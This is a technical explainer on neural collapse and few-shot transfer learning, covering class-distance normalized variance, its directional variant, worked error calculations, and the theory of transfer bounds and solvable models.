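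Papyan and colleagues trained three families of convolutional network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to a version of ImageNet cut to 600 images per class. Every class in a dataset had the same number of images, and they used no data augmentation. For each of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the network with the lowest final test error. This took 480 training runs, each lasting 300 or 350 passes over the data. The collapse continued long after training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% on ImageNet).

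The extra training also raised test accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations, though the median gain was only 0.35 points. Two of the three drops were on ImageNet, where the DenseNet's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. All of these accuracies are on the source classes.

### Why training past zero error leads to collapse

If s_j is the score of class j, the cross-entropy on an image of class c is

$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq c} e^{-(s_c-s_j)}\Big).$$

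The classifier is right as soon as every gap s_c − s_j is positive, but the loss is still above zero and falls further as the gaps widen. Gradient descent therefore keeps changing the network after it classifies every training example correctly. Scaling up all the weights would widen every gap, but training normally includes weight decay, which penalizes large weights. The remaining way to lower the loss is to arrange embeddings of limited length so that the gaps are as wide as possible.

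In a simplified model, training can move every embedding freely and minimizes cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to each embedding's squared length. For fixed final-layer weights, cross-entropy is a convex function of the embedding, so replacing a class's embeddings with their average cannot raise the total cross-entropy. It also lowers the total penalty unless the embeddings were already equal. At the optimum, all embeddings of a class are therefore identical. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021), an earlier version of their work on transfer bounds, cites a proof that under certain conditions every global optimum of this model also has the other properties of neural collapse.

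Papyan and colleagues derived the equal spacing from a different ideal problem. A designer places l centres inside a ball of radius 1, slight random noise blurs each embedding, and a linear classifier has to recover the class. When the noise is very small, nearly all errors come from the closest pair of centres, so the best design makes the smallest distance as large as possible. For any l points of length at most 1,

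$$\sum_{c,c'} \lVert\mu_c-\mu_{c'}\rVert^2 = 2l\sum_c\lVert\mu_c\rVert^2 - 2\Big\lVert\sum_c\mu_c\Big\rVert^2 \le 2l^2 .$$

There are l(l − 1) ordered pairs of different classes, so their squared distances average at most 2l/(l − 1). The smallest squared distance can equal this bound only if all the distances are equal, which means the classes form a simplex.

The other two parts follow. When fixed embeddings are linearly separable, gradient descent on the cross-entropy tends towards the classifier with the widest margin. Papyan and colleagues proved that when each class is a single point at a corner of a simplex, the weight vectors of that classifier are the class centres, up to scale. Because the centres all have the same length, the term −‖μ_c‖² in the nearest-centre score is the same for every class, so the classifier gives its highest score to the class with the nearest centre.

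This reasoning applies only to the images in the training set. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes, collapsed on its training images but not on test images of the same classes. Few-shot transfer is harder still, because it needs a favourable arrangement of classes that had no part in training.

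### CDNV and directional CDNV

Galanti and colleagues needed a measure that applies to any two classes, including new ones. The trace measure in the table averages over all classes at once, so it can look healthy while two particular classes overlap. Their alternative is the class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV. For classes i and j with centres at distance d,

$$V_{ij}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i}{d^2},\qquad \mathrm{Var}_i=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-\mu_i\rVert^2 ,$$

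where the average runs over images x of class i. Var_i adds up the variance in all p directions. A CDNV of 1 means that the typical distance of an embedding from its own centre (the root mean square) equals the distance between the two centres.

But the nearest-centre boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centres, so if the centres are known exactly, only movement along that line, the decision axis, can carry an embedding across it. Directional CDNV counts only this part of the variance:

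$$\tilde V_{ij}=\frac{u^\top\Sigma_i\,u}{d^2},\qquad u=\frac{\mu_j-\mu_i}{d},$$

where Σ_i is the covariance matrix of class i. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, built their analysis on this quantity, which Luthra had introduced with other colleagues in 2025.

Definitions of CDNV differ between papers by a factor of two. Luthra and colleagues (2026) put the sum of the two classes' variances in the numerator, while Galanti and colleagues (2021) use the average. When the classes have equal spread, the 2021 version matches the formula above and the 2026 version is twice as large. Directional CDNV uses one class's variance.

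### A worked example

Take an embedding with p = 256 dimensions and two classes whose centres are d = 4 apart. Let each class have variance σ² = 0.25 in every direction. Then Var_i = 256 × 0.25 = 64, so

$$V=\frac{64}{16}=4,\qquad \tilde V=\frac{0.25}{16}\approx 0.016 .$$

Two classes with a CDNV of 4 can still be almost perfectly separable. Suppose their centres are 4 units apart and a typical embedding is 8 units from its own centre, but the standard deviation along the line joining the centres is only 0.5. The boundary midway between the centres is then four standard deviations from each. If the centres are known and the spread is normal, only about 0.003% of embeddings fall on the wrong side.

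With few labelled images, the estimated centres are themselves off target. Let μ̂_i and μ̂_j be the averages of n labelled embeddings each. The rule misclassifies an image x of class i when the margin

$$M=\lVert f(x)-\hat\mu_j\rVert^2-\lVert f(x)-\hat\mu_i\rVert^2$$

is negative. In this example M is d² = 16 on average for every n. Its variance has four parts.

| Source of variance in M | Formula | 1 shot | 5 shots | Known centres |
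|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the new image along the decision axis | 4d²σ² | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Error in the other class's centre along that axis | 4d²σ²/n | 16 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Chance alignment of the new image with the errors in both centres, over all directions | 8pσ⁴/n | 128 | 25.6 | 0 |
| Squared errors in both centres | 4pσ⁴/n² | 64 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Total variance | | 224 | 47.4 | 16 |
| Mean of M divided by its standard deviation | | 1.07 | 2.32 | 4 |
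| Error, treating M as normal | | 14% | 1% | 0.003% |

The two bottom sources contain the dimension p and account for 192 of the 224 units at one shot. The error in an estimated centre and the deviation of the new image both have components in all 256 directions, and their product varies from image to image in a way unrelated to the class. Averaging more labelled images reduces this noise.

In terms of the two ratios, the error for classes with equal spread in every direction is

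$$\text{error}\approx H\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\tilde V\left(1+\frac1n\right)+\frac{V^2}{p}\left(\frac2n+\frac1{n^2}\right)}}\right),$$

where H(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. CDNV enters only through terms that vanish as n grows, and directional CDNV sets the floor. In this example the CDNV terms are the larger ones up to seven shots, and the directional terms from eight shots on.

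CDNV alone does not determine the error, even when the centres are known. If the same total variance of 64 lies in only 16 directions, with variance 4 in each, and the decision axis is one of them, the CDNV is still 4 but the directional CDNV rises to 4/16 = 0.25. The boundary is then one standard deviation from each centre, and the error with known centres is 16%, which is 5,000 times the error in the original example.

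### Source-class counts and the collapse of new classes

Galanti and colleagues measured whether the tightening of source classes carries over to images and classes outside the training set. They trained wide ResNets and convolutional networks without residual shortcuts on l randomly chosen source classes, with l ranging from 5 up to 60 or 64. The embedding had 256 dimensions. They used miniImageNet, CIFAR-FS, FC100 and EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that they split into 35 source classes and 12 target classes.

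Throughout training, they computed the average CDNV over pairs of classes for training and held-out images of the source classes, and for images of the target classes. They also recorded the accuracy of ridge-regression probes fitted to 100 random 5-way tasks from the target classes. They averaged the results over 20 random initialisations.

During training, CDNV fell on both the training images and the held-out images of the source classes, so the tightening partly generalized to new images. Networks trained on more source classes had higher CDNV on those classes, because the task was harder, but lower CDNV and higher few-shot accuracy on the target classes. On CIFAR-FS, the smallest distance between two target-class centres also tended to grow with the number of source classes.

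The tightness of the source classes predicted transfer poorly in this experiment. The networks trained on five classes had some of the tightest source classes but performed worst on new classes. A network with few classes to separate can discard most of what distinguishes other classes and still reach a very low loss.

Target CDNV stayed above 1 in every setting except EMNIST, so the new classes were far from collapsing to points. Galanti and colleagues attribute the high values to the small number of source classes, at most 64. Even so, a probe on the simplest version of the wide ResNet reached 72.0% on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and 81.5% on CIFAR-FS. As in the worked example, a CDNV above 1 can leave little variance along each decision axis when there are 256 directions. This could explain the accuracy, but Galanti and colleagues did not measure directional CDNV here, so we can't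 tell from their data whether it does.

Networks trained on more source classes also saw more images. A network trained on 60 miniImageNet classes saw 12 times as many different images as one trained on five. But in ImageNet tests by Luo and colleagues, adding images per class soon stopped helping, which suggests that the number of classes itself matters.

A second pattern appears within individual training runs. With 64 source classes and a learning rate that dropped tenfold twice, few-shot accuracy peaked at about the time target CDNV was lowest. This was around step 16,000 on CIFAR-FS and step 20,000 on miniImageNet, shortly after the first learning rate drop. Target CDNV then rose a little and accuracy fell slightly as the network began to overfit to the source classes. Galanti and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy without any target images by keeping the network that was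 most accurate on held-out source images. This raised 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 72.4% to 74.7%.

### Collapse during self-supervised training

Self-supervised training uses no class labels, so the cross-entropy argument does not predict that each class will shrink to a point. If the loss only rewarded similar embeddings for two altered copies of an image, the network could map every image to the same point, so the loss usually includes a regularization term that keeps the embeddings spread out. VICReg, for example, penalizes any coordinate of the embedding that varies too little across images and any pair of coordinates that are correlated.

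In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) found that self-supervised training clusters images by class even without labels. They found that the regularization term drives this clustering, which is surprising because the term is meant to push embeddings apart. The embeddings aligned more closely with the real classes than with random groupings of images. This alignment held for several levels of category, from broad to fine, and grew during training and with depth in the network.

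This kind of clustering can look different from neural collapse. Luthra and colleagues tracked both versions of CDNV while training ResNets and a vision transformer from scratch on miniImageNet for 1,000 passes over the data. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used four self-supervised methods: SimCLR; VICReg; MAE, which hides parts of an image and learns to reconstruct them; and DINOv2, which trains a network to match the outputs of a slowly updated copy of itself.

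| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Directional CDNV | about 1/2 to 2 | about 1/8 to 1/32 |
| Error with known centres, normal spread | 24% to 36% | 8% to 0.2% |

The second row applies the worked example's formula with n set to infinity, so it is an illustration, not a measurement. Ordinary CDNV fell only modestly over the same period, and in some runs it rose for a while. Luthra and colleagues found that within-class variance collapsed quickly along the decision axis but stayed large at right angles to it. All four methods showed this pattern, even though MAE is trained to predict missing pixels and SimCLR to compare whole images.

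In a self-supervised network, two tabby cats can be far apart in many directions without either being closer to the trucks. These off-axis differences may be useful, because a later task may depend on one of them. Luthra and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 without labels on small generated images that varied independently in colour, background style, shape and size. Each of these four factors defines a different way of sorting the same images into classes. At the start of training, the decision axes of different factors overlapped a good deal. By the end, the typical cosine between them was close to zero, so each factor had roughly its own direction. The factors in these generated images were independent by construction, which is rarely true in photographs.

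The miniImageNet measurements are also limited as evidence about unfamiliar classes. Luthra and colleagues measured the networks on the same dataset used to train them, so the training may well have included unlabelled pictures of the measured classes. The results show that self-supervised methods can organise the classes in their training images without labels, but classes absent from those images are a harder test.

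### Predicting few-shot error from geometry

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, had already worked out a formula for few-shot error, as part of a theory of how the brain learns new objects. They treat the embeddings of one class as a cloud, approximately an ellipsoid, and predict the error of the nearest-centre rule on pairs of classes. In the notation used here, the error on images of class i against class j is H(SNR_i), with

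$$\mathrm{SNR}_i=\frac12\cdot\frac{S+\left(\mathrm{Var}_j/\mathrm{Var}_i-1\right)/n}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{nD_i}+\dfrac{O_j}{n}+O_i}} .$$

The formula contains four properties of the clouds:

- The signal S is d²/Var_i, the squared distance between the centres relative to the squared radius of the cloud. It is the inverse of CDNV.
- The bias is the term with Var_j/Var_i. It lowers the error on the smaller cloud and raises it on the larger one.
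- The dimension D_i is the effective number of directions in which class i varies. It equals p if the variance is the same in every direction and 1 if all of it lies along one line.
- The signal–noise overlaps O_i and O_j measure how much of each cloud's spread lies along the decision axis.

For two classes of equal total variance, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by S turns it into

$$\mathrm{SNR}_i=\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\tilde V_{ij}+\tilde V_{ji}/n+V_{ij}^2/(nD_i)}} .$$

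This has the same structure as the formula in the worked example. Directional CDNV determines the error with many shots, and ordinary CDNV matters only in combination with the dimension and the number of shots. For a given CDNV, a higher dimension lowers the error because it leaves less variance for any one direction. The short formula gives about 5% error at one shot on the worked example instead of 14%, because it keeps only the dominant terms and omits others that matter when both clouds vary in the same directions and n is very small.

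The bias term explains an asymmetry that Sorscher and colleagues saw in their data, where a network might mistake a coati for a numbat much more often than the reverse. With one labelled image per class, the distance from a new image to a labelled one includes the labelled image's deviation from its class centre. That deviation is larger for the more variable class, so new images appear closer to the less variable one. If the difference in variance exceeds n times d², the rule misclassifies more than half of the more variable class. The effect disappears as n grows.

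To test the theory, Sorscher and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes and ran the nearest-centre rule on every pair of 1,000 new classes from the larger ImageNet-21k. Average accuracy was 92.0% with one labelled image per class and 98.6% with five, where guessing would give 50%. With five images per class, the same rule scored about 66% on raw pixels and 56% on embeddings from the network with random weights. The trained network's scores are far above the 5-way miniImageNet results, but each test involves only two classes, and the network had trained on many more source classes. The geometric formula predicted the error accurately throughout.

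Across architectures, networks with higher accuracy on the 1,000 training classes also did better on new classes (correlation 0.92). Luo and colleagues saw this relationship reverse on datasets unlike ImageNet. It did not reverse here, perhaps because the photographs of the new classes are the same kind as those of the training classes.

Sorscher and colleagues also applied the theory to recordings of neurons in macaque monkeys. Few-shot accuracy rose along the monkeys' visual pathway, from the early areas V1 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex, which responds to whole objects, just as it rose from layer to layer in the networks. The same simple rule gave accurate few-shot learning from activity in the inferotemporal cortex. But the geometry behind the rising accuracy differed markedly between monkeys and networks.

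St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found a similar difference in people using functional MRI, which records brain activity through blood flow. Few-shot accuracy differed across areas of the human visual cortex because of the signal, the distance between class centres, whereas it differed across the layers of most networks because of the dimension. In a later version of the paper, they also trained a network to predict each person's brain activity from an image, to remove the noise of repeated scans and cover more classes. They used the predicted activity to run 5-shot tests on about a million pairs of ImageNet classes, and error fell as the two classes became less related in meaning.

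*Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) extends the theory from object classes to abstract rules, using puzzles in which each row of pictures follows a rule. The embeddings of rows that follow the same rule form a cloud, just as the embeddings of a class do, and the formula accurately predicts how well a network tells unfamiliar rules apart.

### What a match between geometry and accuracy can show

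The accuracy of a nearest-centre rule depends only on the embeddings of the classes being compared, so predicting it well from the centres and spreads of the clouds is partly a matter of arithmetic. A good prediction does show that the finer shape of the clouds hardly matters, which was not obvious, since real clouds are not ellipsoids. But it doesn't explain why training produces such clouds for classes outside the training set, because the formula would work just as well for an embedding designed by hand.

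Measuring the geometry also takes far more labelled images than a few-shot task provides. When each class centre is estimated from n images, the squared distance between two centres is overestimated by (Var_i + Var_j)/n on average. In the worked example with five shots per class, the average estimate is 16 + 128/5 = 41.6 instead of the true 16, so the CDNV would be about 1.5 instead of 4. CDNV and the formula of Sorscher and colleagues can explain the accuracy of an embedding afterwards, or help to compare embeddings on a benchmark with many images per class, but a user with only five images per class cannot use them to predict how well a probe will do.

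The link between tight classes and good transfer is also only a correlation, and training changes both together. In the experiment by Galanti and colleagues, adding source classes changed the target CDNV, the number of training images and the difficulty of the source task at once. Papyan and colleagues saw test accuracy and collapse increase together, but longer training could have caused both. Testing whether tighter classes themselves improve transfer requires experiments that change the arrangement on purpose, and in some of these, tighter source classes made transfer to new classes worse.

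## Theory of transfer after supervised pretraining

Cross-entropy trains a network only to separate its source classes, so a theory of transfer needs an assumption that links those classes to the new ones. Galanti and colleagues assume that both are random draws from the same population of classes. Just as a classifier trained on enough random photographs of cats usually recognises a new one, an embedding that separates enough random classes should separate further classes from the same population. Their proof dates from 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in 2026.

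### Classes as random draws

The model assumes a large population of classes, each a probability distribution over images. A network trains on m images from each of l source classes drawn at random from this population. The transfer task uses n labeled images from each of k target classes, drawn from the same population independently of the source classes. The theorem bounds the transfer error, averaged over the random target draws.

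If the source classes are drawn at random from a population of classes, a network with low training loss is unlikely to merge many of the classes outside its training set. With several hundred source classes, an embedding that merged a large share of the population's classes would almost certainly merge some of the source classes too, and its training loss would be high.

Training chooses the network by its performance on those same source classes, so a flexible enough network could separate them using features that other classes lack. The proof therefore has to cover every network of a given depth at once, including whichever one training finds, and the bound weakens as the networks get more flexible.

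### The proof, step by step

With k target classes, the nearest-centre rule makes a mistake when at least one of the k − 1 wrong centres is closer to the image than the right one. The probability of a mistake is at most the sum of the probabilities that each wrong centre is closer. All classes come from the same population, so every term in the sum has the same expected value, and the transfer error is at most k − 1 times the expected error on two random classes. If that pairwise error is 1%, the bound for a 5-way task is 4%.

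The next step replaces the error count with a smoother quantity. For an image of class i, let r be its distance to the estimated centre of its own class minus its distance to the estimated centre of class j. The rule errs when r is positive. An error count jumps from 0 to 1 at that point, so a tiny change in the embedding can flip it, which makes it hard to control over many networks at once. The soft-margin loss rises gradually instead:

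$$\ell_\Delta(r)=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1+r/\Delta)\big).$$

The loss is never smaller than the error count, and changing r by one unit changes the loss by at most 1/Δ. A wider margin Δ makes the loss smoother but also stricter, since it penalises images that the rule classifies correctly by less than Δ.

The main step of the proof uses the average loss over pairs of source classes to estimate the expected loss on two new classes. With l source classes there are l(l − 1) ordered pairs, but they share classes, so the usual theory for averages of independent terms does not apply. Galanti and colleagues instead use a result of Maurer and Pontil (2019) for more general functions of independent inputs. Swapping one source class for another affects only the pairs that contain it, a fraction 2/l of the total, so the average changes by order 1/l. Random fluctuations of that size from l independent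 classes add up to about √l × 1/l = 1/√l. The factor in front of 1/√l grows with the complexity of the network.

A user can measure the loss only on m training images of each source class, not on the full class distributions. A similar argument shows that this measured loss is close to the true loss, with an error of order n²/√m.

The last step brings in the geometry. Suppose for simplicity that the class centres are known exactly and lie a distance d apart. If an image of class i is closer to the centre of class j, it must be at least d/2 away from its own. The average squared distance from its own centre is Var_i, and by Markov's inequality a non-negative quantity exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. Therefore

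$$\Pr(\text{error})\le\frac{\mathrm{Var}_i}{(d/2)^2}=4V_{ij},$$

where V_ij is the CDNV, the within-class spread relative to the squared distance between centres. With a margin and with centres estimated from n images, the proof gives 12(1 + 1/n)V_ij + (100/n)(V_ij + V_ji), as long as Δ is at most a tenth of the distance between the centres.

### The bound and its terms

Put together and stripped of constants and logarithms, the theorem states that, with high probability over the source classes and images,

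$$\text{transfer error}\ \lesssim\ (k-1)\,\operatorname*{Avg}_{i\neq j}V_{ij}\;+\;(k-1)\,\frac{C(f)\,B}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{n^2}{\sqrt m}+\frac{1}{\sqrt l}\right).$$

The average CDNV is taken over pairs of source classes and uses only training images, so anyone can compute it after pretraining. Neural collapse reduces it.

Increasing the number of source classes, l, shrinks the 1/√l term, and increasing the number of images per class, m, cannot make up for too few classes. Galanti (2026), in *Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning*, gives the extreme case where each class consists of copies of a single picture, so raising m would add no information about other classes.

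The n² in the other term makes it grow with the number of labelled target images, although more images ought to help. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to their proof technique and consider only small n.

The factor C(f)B/Λ is large when the network could spread its embeddings widely but places two source classes close together. C(f) is the product of the Frobenius norms of the layers' weight matrices (each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights), B is the length of the longest input, and Λ is the smallest distance between the centres of any two source classes. Doubling all the embeddings doubles both C(f) and Λ, so the ratio stays the same. The factor uses the smallest distance because one margin has to suit every pair of classes. The proof takes Δ = Λ/40. Full neural collapse puts all the centres at equal distances from each other, which makes Λ as large as it can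 be for centres of a given length. In the CIFAR-FS experiments of Galanti and colleagues, Λ tended to grow during training.

If the source classes collapse completely while l and m grow, and C(f)B/Λ stays bounded, the right-hand side tends to zero for any fixed n, including n = 1.

Two further theorems are meant to reduce the bound's dependence on CDNV, which can be positive even when the nearest-centre rule separates two classes perfectly. For example, if the embeddings of two classes lie on circles of radius 1 with centres 4 apart, the rule separates them with a gap between them, but their CDNV is 1/16. The second theorem replaces the CDNV term with the share of training embeddings near or beyond the boundary, which is zero in this example, plus a CDNV term that shrinks as 1/n². It also uses a smaller margin, which makes the rest of the bound larger. The third theorem multiplies the CDNV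 by roughly 1/p + 1/n if each class's training embeddings are spherically symmetric around their centre. No finite set of distinct points has exactly that symmetry, so this result is best treated as an idealisation.

### The flaw in the 2021 proof

Galanti and colleagues (2021) argued that neural collapse carries over to new images of the source classes and then to new classes. If the CDNV between source classes was small, the expected CDNV between target classes would also be small, and a small CDNV means few errors.

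The trouble is that the expected CDNV between new classes can be infinite even when errors are rare. Suppose the class centres are spread evenly along a segment of length 1 and every class has the same small variance v. The distance t between two random centres has density 2(1 − t), so the expected CDNV is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{v}{t^2}\,2(1-t)\,dt=\infty$$

for every v above zero. The few pairs whose centres nearly coincide are responsible. The nearest-centre rule does badly only on those same few pairs, so its overall error still goes to zero as v does.

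In the published version, Galanti and colleagues argue more generally that infinitely many centres in a bounded region must come arbitrarily close together, so the expected CDNV is infinite. That conclusion does not always follow, because when centres spread smoothly over three or more dimensions, close pairs are rare enough for the average to stay finite. Their second objection to the 2021 proof is harder to answer. The proof's bound on the target CDNV divided by the smallest distance between any two class centres under any allowed network, and that distance would be zero if one allowed network mapped every image to the same point.

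Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transfer Learning via Neural Collapse*, called several of the 2021 assumptions unrealistic and relaxed them. The revised proof uses the soft-margin loss instead of the CDNV to generalize from source classes to new ones. This loss never exceeds 1, so a pair of nearly identical classes can add at most 1 to a sum of losses, while it could add any amount to a sum of CDNVs. The CDNV enters only at the end, for the l source classes at hand, whose smallest pairwise distance Λ can be measured.

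### The size of the bound with real numbers

The full theorem includes its constants, so we can compute the bound for a typical benchmark. The source-class term carries a factor of 14,200, because the proof produces a constant of 355 and then divides by Δ = Λ/40. Embeddings have length at most C(f)B, so two centres are at most 2C(f)B apart, and the ratio C(f)B/Λ is at least 1/2. The table uses 1/2, the most favourable value, with two target classes and a plain ten-layer network with p = 256.

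| Part of the bound | Setting | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Source classes | l = 64, as in miniImageNet | 6,400 |
| Source classes | l = 21,000, about the size of ImageNet-21k | 550 |
| Source images | m = 600, one shot | 3,900 |
| Source images | m = 600, five shots | 21,500 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so these values don't constrain it. The source-class term alone would need about 15 billion source classes to fall below 1. The bound is even looser for real networks, because C(f) is a crude measure of flexibility. A layer that passes 256 numbers through unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 16, and ten such layers multiply C(f) by about a trillion. The CDNV term has a coefficient of 896 at one shot, so even with unlimited source classes and images, the bound would fall below the 50% error of guessing between two classes only if the average source CDNV were below about 0.0006.

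The abstract nonetheless describes the result as, to its authors' knowledge, the first transfer bound that is "non-vacuous in the few-shot setting". The body of the paper calls the bounds "typically loose" and offers them as a proof of concept. The two descriptions are compatible if "non-vacuous" refers to the limit, where the bound can reach zero with a handful of labelled target images. The bound is vacuous for any existing network. *Weight-Space Learning for Certifiable Few-shot Transfer Learning* (2026) likewise reports that existing approaches give vacuous bounds when there are few examples.

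The qualitative argument still matches some measurements. In the bound, a small l lowers the CDNV term and raises the 1/√l term. This fits the results for networks trained on only five classes, which had tight source classes but transferred poorly.

The theory fits the measured target classes less well. Even in the simplest case, with known centres, the error bound 4V_ij exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, once the CDNV passes 1/4. The target CDNV was above 1 almost everywhere, so the CDNV inequality cannot explain the accuracy of probes on these networks.

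### What a shared population excludes

Galanti says explicitly that there is no reason to expect the theorem to apply if the target classes come from a different population than the source classes. In their ImageNet experiment, Vinyals and colleagues held out random classes, which satisfied this assumption, and separately held out every dog breed, which violated it. Accuracy on the held-out classes was far lower for the dog breeds.

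A similar contrast appears between CIFAR-FS, which splits its classes at random, and FC100, which splits the same classes by category. With the same network and recipe, Galanti and colleagues got a 5-shot accuracy of 81.5% on CIFAR-FS and 57.2% on FC100. The gap is also partly due to FC100's 20 test classes resembling one another more, since they belong to only four categories.

Even if the assumption used a wider population, say all the classes that photographs can show, the theorem would cover only the average task from that population, such as telling a bridge from a mushroom. A user may need to separate five species of fungus, a task that would almost never be drawn at random, so performance on it can be poor even when the average is excellent. The theorem also treats the source classes as a random sample, but people choose the classes in a dataset, and ImageNet has far more dog breeds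 than a random sample of the visible world would contain.

### Bounds that need diverse source tasks

An older line of theory starts from many source tasks instead of one classification problem with many classes. *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) studies regression tasks that all depend on the same unknown embedding φ. The output in source task t is w_t·φ(x) plus noise, where each task has its own weight vector w_t. The learner fits one shared embedding and all the weight vectors to the source data, then freezes the embedding and fits a new weight vector to the target data.

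Let l now be the number of source tasks, m the examples in each, n the total number of target examples, and d₀ the number of input dimensions. If the embedding is a linear map to p dimensions, the extra error on the target task is of order

$$\frac{d_0\,p}{l\,m}+\frac{p}{n},$$

against d₀/n for learning the target task alone. The embedding has d₀p adjustable numbers, and all lm source examples help to fit them. The n target examples only have to fit p more. With 10,000 input dimensions, a 10-dimensional embedding, 100 source tasks of 10,000 examples each and 100 target examples, each term is 0.1, compared with 100 without transfer.

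Assuming that the source tasks are random is not enough to prove this result. Under that assumption, Maurer and colleagues proved a bound in 2016 with a term of order 1/√l, and they gave an example in which no method can avoid this term, however many examples each task has. A random sample of tasks may leave out something required for the target task.

Du and colleagues therefore assume that the source tasks are diverse. For every unit vector u in the embedding space, they require

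$$\sum_{t=1}^{l}(w_t\cdot u)^2\ \ge\ c\,\frac{l}{p}$$

for some constant c. The weight vectors have lengths of about 1, so l/p is an even share for each direction, and the condition means that the source tasks rely on every direction of the embedding to a similar degree. If all of them depended on colour and none on shape, no amount of source data would teach the network shape. The condition also needs at least p source tasks. By analogy, the 64 source classes of miniImageNet could not cover all 640 dimensions of a ResNet-12 embedding, although the part of it that matters may be much smaller.

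Du and colleagues also require the source inputs to vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. If the source inputs vary less than the target inputs in some direction, the bound gets proportionally worse.

Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, extend the idea to other losses and to last layers that need not be linear. Their bound is of order

$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{emb}}+l\,C_{\text{last}}}{l\,m}}+\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{last}}}{n}},$$

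where the two C's measure the complexity of the family of embeddings and of the family of last layers, and ν measures how well the source tasks cover the features. As coverage gets poorer, ν shrinks and the bound grows. The theorem assumes that the true embedding belongs to the family the learner searches, and that every task has the same distribution of inputs. Transfer to new classes breaks the second assumption, because photographs of fungi do not appear in a source task without fungi.

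Galanti and colleagues object that such bounds need enough target examples to fit a classifier in the embedding space. The objection holds for the p/n term. With p = 640 and the 25 labelled images of a 5-way 5-shot task, p/n is about 26. The objection applies less to another result of Du and colleagues, for linear embeddings with many dimensions and a limit on the size of the weights. The target term in that result depends on how much the inputs vary in their most variable direction, divided by n, and not on the number of dimensions. Neither result uses the clustering of classes, so neither can explain why one image per class is often enough.

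### Models that can be solved exactly

Bounds only limit the error, so a third group of papers simplifies the network until the error can be calculated exactly. In these models, the overlap between what the network learned in pretraining and what the target task needs determines how well transfer works.

Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025), in *Features are fate*, analyse deep networks without any nonlinear operation. The source task is to predict β_s·x and the target task β_t·x, where the two unit vectors form an angle θ. Pretraining has unlimited data and starts from very small weights. Such a network is free to keep all the input directions in its last hidden layer, but training leaves only β_s. The embedding of every input then lies on a single line. A new last layer, fitted to n target examples with noise variance σ², has an expected error of

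$$\sin^2\theta+\frac{\sigma^2+\sin^2\theta}{n-2}.$$

The first part is the share of the target function outside the direction the network kept, and it never vanishes. The second part vanishes quickly because there is only one number to fit.

The table shows the results of the paper's formulas for all three approaches with 500 input dimensions and σ = 0.2. Always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

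| Target examples | From scratch | Frozen, θ = 30° | Fine-tuned, θ = 30° | Frozen, θ = 75° | Fine-tuned, θ = 75° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| 400 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

With similar tasks and few examples, a frozen embedding does far better than training from scratch. At 30° it loses its advantage at about 580 examples, because beyond that point the target data provide more information than the embedding retains. At 75° the frozen embedding is worse than training from scratch at every sample size in the table, and fine-tuning on 50 examples is worse than predicting zero. Penalizing the new last layer's weights does not help, because it shrinks the one useful direction.

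Tahir and colleagues prove that standard distances between the source and target data need not predict transfer. In their experiments with two-layer ReLU networks, the error of a frozen embedding depended mainly on how much of the target function lay outside the span of the learned features.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, drop the assumption that pretraining discards everything else. In their linear model, the embedding keeps every input direction and amplifies the source direction by an amount χ that grows with the strength of feature learning. Let ν₂, which is less than 1, be the number of target examples per input dimension. With unlimited source data and no noise, the error of a new last layer is

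$$(1-\nu_2)\left[1-\cos^2\theta\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\chi\nu_2)^2}\right)\right].$$

The factor 1 − ν₂ is the error without pretraining, and the bracket never exceeds 1, so in this regime pretraining cannot increase the error. For ν₂ = 0.1 and χ = 10, pretraining reduces the error from 0.90 to 0.39 when θ = 30°, but only to 0.85 when θ = 75°.

When source data are limited, the network also amplifies directions that reflect noise, and transfer can hurt performance on the target task. Very strong feature learning leaves almost only the source direction in the features, as in the model of Tahir and colleagues, and works well only if the target function lies substantially along that direction. On real images, Lauditi and colleagues also found that strong feature learning in pretraining helped when source data were plentiful but could hurt when they were scarce.

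*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer classifier after a single step of gradient descent. When the classifier learns to separate two classes, the learned part of its embedding depends on an input x only through β·x, where β points along the difference between the average inputs of the two classes. A new class forms a tight cluster if its average input has a large component along β, whether positive or negative. Two new classes move apart if their components have opposite signs. If the signs match, the original classifier would give both classes the same label, and they become harder to separate as they grow more similar to the training class with that label.

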